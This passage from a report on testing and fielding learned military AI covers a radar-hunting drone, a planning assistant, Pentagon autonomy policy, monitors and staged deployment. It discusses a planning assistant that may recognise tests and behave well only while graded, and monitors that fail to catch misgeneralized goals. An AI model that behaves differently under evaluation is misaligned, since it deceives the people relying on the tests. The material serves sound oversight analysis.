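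Decision trees are difficult to train by reinforcement learning because their abrupt yes-or-no splits do not suit the gradual adjustments used to train neural networks. Engineers can instead train a network and then fit a tree that imitates it, but the tree may differ from the network that controls the system. Marton trains the tree directly, so engineers can read the exact rules the system follows. In a case study on a simple grid task, reading the tree revealed a misgeneralized goal.

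The launcher drone's policy might turn out to be a decision tree that checks only whether there is a radar signal above a certain strength and whether its source is within reach. An engineer would see at once that the camera plays no part in the decision to attack. Reading the tree would show, without another flight, which of the four rules that fitted the 400 trials the policy follows. It could also show that a policy has no input from which to recognise a test, and so cannot behave differently during one.

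However, Marton lists images and text among the areas where tree-based models struggle. A drone with a camera would probably need a neural network to turn each picture into an answer such as "launcher visible", and the tree would not show whether the network had relied on the vehicle or the grass around it. A small tree also could not do the work of the planning assistant's language model.

The tools available for language models read or alter the network's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Reading this activity could help the evaluator estimate how many of the 400 exercises the assistant recognised as tests. Suppressing the network's representation of a grader and repeating an exercise could show whether the assistant's good behaviour depended on that representation. Both methods would require access to the network itself, which a supplier may be unwilling to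 give.

They would also require confidence that the tool had found the right representation. The CoinRun agent's critic clearly but wrongly indicated what the agent would do. A monitor may also detect nothing because it missed what was there.

A military model may also have had further training on classified data, and testers would then have to recheck the inspection tools on the retrained model. For the planning assistant, inspection is most useful for choosing what to test. If a monitor detects signs of grader awareness whenever a scenario mentions casualties, the evaluator can vary the mention of casualties in the next exercise and has a reason to discount the clean results from the last one.

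## Deciding whether to field, and within what limits

Some doubt about what the launcher drone has learned will remain after the separating tests, the red team's attacks and any inspection of its network. Officials must then decide whether to field it anyway. If they do, they can restrict where it flies, who approves its targets and how many drones fly at once.

### What the Pentagon's standard requires

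Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012. The 2023 version calls for testing and training that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The 2012 version said that these measures would "ensure" it. The newer standard is weaker but more realistic, since no finite number of trials can ensure how a learned policy will behave.

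The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A drone that might hit a hospital therefore needs stronger evidence than one that could only hit a decoy by mistake. The directive makes one senior official responsible for research into minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets no threshold itself and does not say how much confidence is sufficient.

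Its definition of failure covers both capability failures and wrong objectives. A drone that circles in smoke has failed, and so has one that flies skilfully to a civilian airport and attacks the radar, but only the second has made an unintended engagement. A drone that flies past a silent launcher hasn't made one either, but it may have made that mistake because of the same objective that would send it to the airport. An evaluator who counted only unintended engagements could miss this sign of a wrong objective.

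If the air force were American, three senior officials would have to approve the drone before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that attack only the individual targets or specific groups an operator has selected, along with some supervised defensive systems. The drone would not be exempt if it were ordered to attack any launcher in a district, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

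The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements. Legislative text catalogued by ETO AGORA would require the Secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

Outsiders know little about how reviewers apply the standard. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Evaluators therefore have no public record of past decisions to show them what "sufficient" has meant.

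### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and orders a review every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before this, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Public reporting does not establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what a revised text would require of testers.

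The memorandum defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives". A drone that hunts radar signals through smoke and jamming might count as robust, depending on how testers measure performance, but it would not be steerable toward launchers. If the revised directive required separate evidence of each, testers would have a formal reason to look for wrong objectives as well as poor performance.

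The White House gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. White House officials will review the methods before any are published, so some may remain secret. A separate plan for computing resources is supposed to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Proposals differ on what the revised directive should cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That could extend the directive to software such as the planning assistant, which the 2023 version excludes unless it is part of a weapon.

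Congress may add rules of its own. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on one attempt. Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reports that Congress was still considering at least some safeguards in late October.

### Who can check the evidence

The 2023 directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous weapon, whichever route it takes through the acquisition system. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, evaluates only the programs it oversees. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization that cut the office's civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and estimated that the changes would save $300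 million a year.

The number of programs under oversight also fell, from 265 to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites GAO. Breaking Defense instead gives 173 as the number before the oversight office removed 90 programs. By the letter's figures, the oversight office went from about two programs per civilian post to almost six, not counting military staff.

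GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The missing expertise includes electronic warfare, which someone would need to understand to ask whether the launcher's radar was ever off. Staff told GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

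Oversight is weakest on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and new weapons. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Yet the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid some tests. GAO has asked whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee such programs.

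If the launcher drone took this route, the service that wanted it might be the only organization to examine its 400 trials. The service's testers could still do good work, but nobody independent would check their assumption that launchers always transmit.

The Pentagon's specialist office for the responsible use of AI is also short of staff, with three of its ten authorized posts filled as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In October, GAO reported that officials said AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage, both close to what the launcher drone does.

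### When waiting costs more than a mistake

The Pentagon issued three memoranda on January 9, 2026 that together set an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In its AI strategy from that month, the department judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. This argument is serious because an air force waiting for the drone may have to send crews against the same launchers, and some of those crews will die.

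Critics reply that a bad strike can do harm far beyond the target. In a June letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American access, basing or overflight. This would give adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents. The senator also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis.

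Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called frontier AI "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in a weapon of this kind. Amodei's objection concerned large general-purpose models, so it is little evidence about the reliability of a narrow policy like the launcher drone's.

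Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the test. Let w be the chance that the drone has a wrong objective that the test would catch, H the harm it would do if fielded with that objective, d the harm from each month without the drone, and m the length of the test in months. If a failed test leads to a quick repair, testing first is better when:

w × H > d × m

Suppose that w is 10%, H is 20 lives and d is four lives a month. A separating test that takes three days, or a tenth of a month, saves two lives, but the delay leads to 0.4 deaths. A program of 30,000 trials would take more than eight years, and that delay would lead to nearly 400 deaths.

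The strategy's judgment is therefore reasonable about the second test but wrong about the first. All these numbers are invented, and w is especially hard to estimate, but three days would be too long to wait only if the commander were already very sure of the drone's objective. Critics could argue that H should be much larger because it includes lost bases and allies.

### Limits on time, area and number

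The Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend, and within any other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Limiting the search area makes the drone less likely to meet something that its learned and intended objectives would treat differently. Suppose radar emitters that don't belong to launchers are scattered at random, with an average of one per 2,000 square kilometres. A drone searching 2,000 square kilometres has a 63% chance of having at least one in its area. In a square ten kilometres on each side, the chance is about 5%. A time limit also helps, because a reconnaissance report that found no other emitters becomes less reliable every hour.

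Engineers can enforce these limits with ordinary code that checks the drone's position and clock and disarms the warhead when either is out of bounds. They can read this code and test it separately from the learned policy. Because the code doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, it is one of the few safeguards that also work against an objective nobody has thought of. But it needs the drone's correct position, so an enemy who can fake GPS signals may be able to shift the area where the warhead stays armed.

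The rule about stopping or asking is less helpful because it stops some capability failures but not a competent attack on the wrong target. A drone that gets lost in smoke will exceed its time limit, and the rule will end its attack. A drone that hunts radar signals and finds an airport inside the permitted area with 20 minutes left can easily complete its attack within the limits, so the rule never applies.

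Commanders can make up for part of this with other constraints. They can forbid strikes near known hospitals and airports, or require a separate camera system to confirm a launcher before the warhead is armed. The ban on strikes works whatever the drone's objective is, but it cannot protect a field hospital that opened yesterday, which commanders may not know about. The camera check works only if that system did not learn the same misleading cue.

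It is also useful to limit how many drones are in the air before anyone has assessed their strikes. Because every drone runs the same policy, 100 drones launched together could all make the same mistake. If the air force launches five and waits for reconnaissance of the results, it risks only five such mistakes before it can stop. But waiting slows the campaign, which gives launcher crews time to move.

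### Monitors that miss a familiar-looking mistake

The directive also requires a monitoring regime to be in place before fielding, to identify changes in the weapon's environment, input data or use that could contribute to failures. Developers often propose an onboard detector of unfamiliar inputs, which compares the drone's sensor data with its training data and raises an alarm when the difference passes a set threshold.

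Detectors of unfamiliar inputs seem poorly suited to finding wrong objectives. A research agenda on "generalization and caution" in AI reports that sophisticated versions miss goal misgeneralization and do worse than a simple heuristic. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) suggests one reason. It tested an agent that could ask for help in CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a coin they were supposed to collect. Help improved the agent's performance, but methods that relied on its internal state asked only after it had already made mistakes. The agent did not appear to represent the coin internally, so a coin in the wrong place could not make its internal state unusual.

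The launcher drone could have the same blind spot. For most of every flight, its receiver picks up nothing. If its network has learned to ignore the camera, a launcher that isn't transmitting produces the same internal activity as an empty field, which is the activity the network produces most often. A detector that monitors this activity will raise no alarm as the drone flies past the launcher.

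A detector that compares the raw camera images with the training data might detect more differences, but many of them would be harmless. Suppose the drone is about to attack the wrong target in ten of 1,000 combat missions. If the detector catches nine of those but also raises an alarm in 20% of the other missions because of smoke, snow or unfamiliar buildings, it will produce 198 false alarms. An operator who has checked 22 false alarms for each real one may begin to ignore the alarms.

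Monitoring the enemy's behaviour may be more productive than monitoring the drone's inputs. Other aircraft can record whether each launcher they find has its radar on. If 30% of launchers in the theatre are silent, there is a 97% chance that the first ten found will include at least one silent launcher. Staff can then compare this with the range log, in which every radar was on, and suspend use of the drone before it meets many silent launchers. The method needs no access to the network, but it does require a record of whether the radars were on.

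### Asking an operator for help

A system that can recognise its own uncertainty could ask a person what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can consult a mentor as it faces a long series of decisions, any of which could cause an irreversible disaster. They prove that if the learner can apply an answer to similar situations, and the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner's overall chance of avoiding disaster approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero. Without such a restriction on the mentor, a learner must in general either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a disaster.

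A simplified version shows how the number of questions can stay limited. Suppose the drones describe each situation by two measurements, such as signal strength and how closely the object resembles a launcher, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that situations within 0.1 of each other on both scales always require the same decision. The two scales can then be divided into a grid of 100 squares, each 0.1 wide. The first time any drone meets a situation in a given square, it asks an operator, and the whole fleet reuses the answer. The fleet asks at most 100 questions, however many missions it flies. With ten measurements, though, the grid has ten billion cells, and the limit is too high to be much use.

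The guarantee also depends on measuring similarity by the right features. If the drone compares situations only by signal strength, it may put an airport's radar in the same category as a launcher's. It will then reuse the answer "attack" instead of asking the question that would have exposed its wrong objective.

The guarantee also assumes that the mentor can answer, which jamming can prevent. If the drone asks for help in 20% of its missions and jamming blocks 70% of those requests, it must decide what to do without an answer in 14% of missions. Under the 2023 directive, a drone that cannot stay within its constraints without further input has to stop. Stopping is safer, but it lets an enemy protect a launcher by jamming the radio link.

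If commanders let the drone proceed when nobody answers its request for permission, an enemy can remove the human check by jamming the link. The drone will then act alone in the situations it was unsure about. Armed forces want autonomy partly because jamming cuts radio links, as it often does in Ukraine, so they will be under pressure to let the drone proceed without an answer. A drone that must get permission is most useful where the link is reliable, but a remotely piloted drone might do much the same job there.

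### Fielding in stages

Before letting the drone attack unsupervised, an air force can also study it in combat conditions. It could begin by flying the drone unarmed near the front and recording which objects it would have attacked, while other aircraft established what was really there. If they found 60 launchers along its route, 18 of them emitting no signals, a drone that hunted signals would ignore most of the 18. That pattern would be clear within days.

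Next, operators could approve each target. The air force should record every target the drone proposes, including those the operators refuse. If operators review 300 proposals and find no bad ones, the air force can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of proposals are bad under the conditions flown. The air force still needs other aircraft to look for launchers the drone never proposed.

This order fits the Department of Defense directive well. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need the senior review. The three officials could therefore have combat data when they decide whether to allow unsupervised attacks. But the exemption from review covers only weapons with no autonomous mode, so the air force would have to remove that mode from the drones it sent to the front or obtain approval first.

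Staged fielding has weaknesses too. Enemy crews have little reason to develop decoys against an unarmed drone, so the early stages may show only how it behaves before the enemy adapts. Operators also send the drone where they expect it to do well. And a language model such as the planning assistant might detect that it was still being tested.

GAO's leading practices for developing products include involving testers early, testing repeatedly and getting repeated feedback from users. GAO found that Pentagon test policies largely omit these practices for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. An evaluator who wanted to field the drone in stages might have to write the plan with little guidance from policy.

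### Retraining on combat data

Each stage produces data that developers can use to improve the drone. The directive encourages this by requiring reviewers to verify before fielding that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But using data from the drone's own attacks may reinforce the wrong objective.

Suppose 30% of the launchers along the drone's routes are silent, and the drone hits almost all the transmitting ones but only a tenth of the silent ones, by luck. If developers retrain it on footage of successful strikes, only about 4% of the launchers in the new data (three of every 73) will be silent. The data will leave out most of the examples that could correct the drone's mistake, so developers need to add the launchers that other aircraft found and the drone ignored.

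Every update also weakens the evidence from trials of the old policy. The evaluator can estimate by how much:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of missions in which the two versions act differently

Engineers can measure the last term by feeding recordings of old flights to both versions. If the new version would have chosen the same action at every step, the flight would have gone the same way. Suppose the versions agree throughout 3,000 recorded flights that are typical of the range trials. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that they differ in fewer than 0.1% of such flights. Adding this to the 0.75% bound from the 400 trials gives a combined bound of 0.85%, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

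An update meant to fix one problem usually changes other behavior too. If the two versions act differently in 5% of flights, the old trials can't support a bound below 5.75%, and the evaluator needs new trials of the flights that changed. Small changes also add up. After ten weekly updates, each compared only with the one before, the bound has risen to 1.75% and the evaluator has much less confidence in it. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing each update directly with the version used in the trials.

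The directive calls for more testing after changes, but its most specific rules may miss a change of objective. They require additional tests for each new or revised operating state, such as a new search mode, and possibly a full retest if the permitted transitions between states change. A retrained drone could keep the same states (search, attack and return home) and the same transitions while using a completely different rule to decide what to attack. Testers would have to catch this under the directive's general requirement to check whether an update has degraded critical safety features. For the launcher drone, that check should always include the separating tests.

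### A decision record for the drone

Suppose the first version of the drone flew past silent launchers in its separating tests. Its developers retrained it with the radar off in half the simulated runs and a penalty for strikes beside hospitals. The new version then passed the 12-flight design, 200 trials against silent launchers, 200 against transmitting ones and 60 beside a mock hospital. The evaluator's record might read as follows:

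| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | At most a 1.5% failure rate against either kind of launcher, and 4.9% beside a hospital, each at 95% confidence |
| Still unknown | Launchers that use a distant radar; cues nobody has named; how the enemy will respond |
| Decision | Approve strikes that an operator confirms; defer unsupervised strikes |
| Limits | An area of 10 by 10 kilometres; one hour; no known hospital in the area; five drones at a time |
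| If the radio link fails | Return without attacking |
| Monitoring | Other aircraft log each launcher's radar state; operators log every proposed target |
| Suspend if | The drone proposes a target that is not a launcher, or flies past a launcher in plain view |
| After any update | Compare with the tested version and repeat the separating tests |
| Expires | After three months, or when the enemy introduces a new launcher or decoy |

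Much of the caution comes from the hospital entry, because 60 clean trials cannot rule out a strike rate as high as 4.9%. Another 240 clean trials would lower that bound to about 1%. Until then, keeping the drone away from hospitals is easier than proving that it will not strike them.

A commander facing heavy jamming could reasonably object to the rule about the radio link, since it would send many drones home. The evaluator could propose allowing unsupervised strikes in areas where recent reconnaissance has found no civilians, friendly troops or emitters other than launchers. A drone with a wrong objective would have less to attack there, and tight limits on area and time would partly substitute for an operator's supervision. That change would make the drone an autonomous weapon under the directive, so the decision would go to the three senior officials. They should see the log of refused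 targets and missed launchers, as well as the hit rate.
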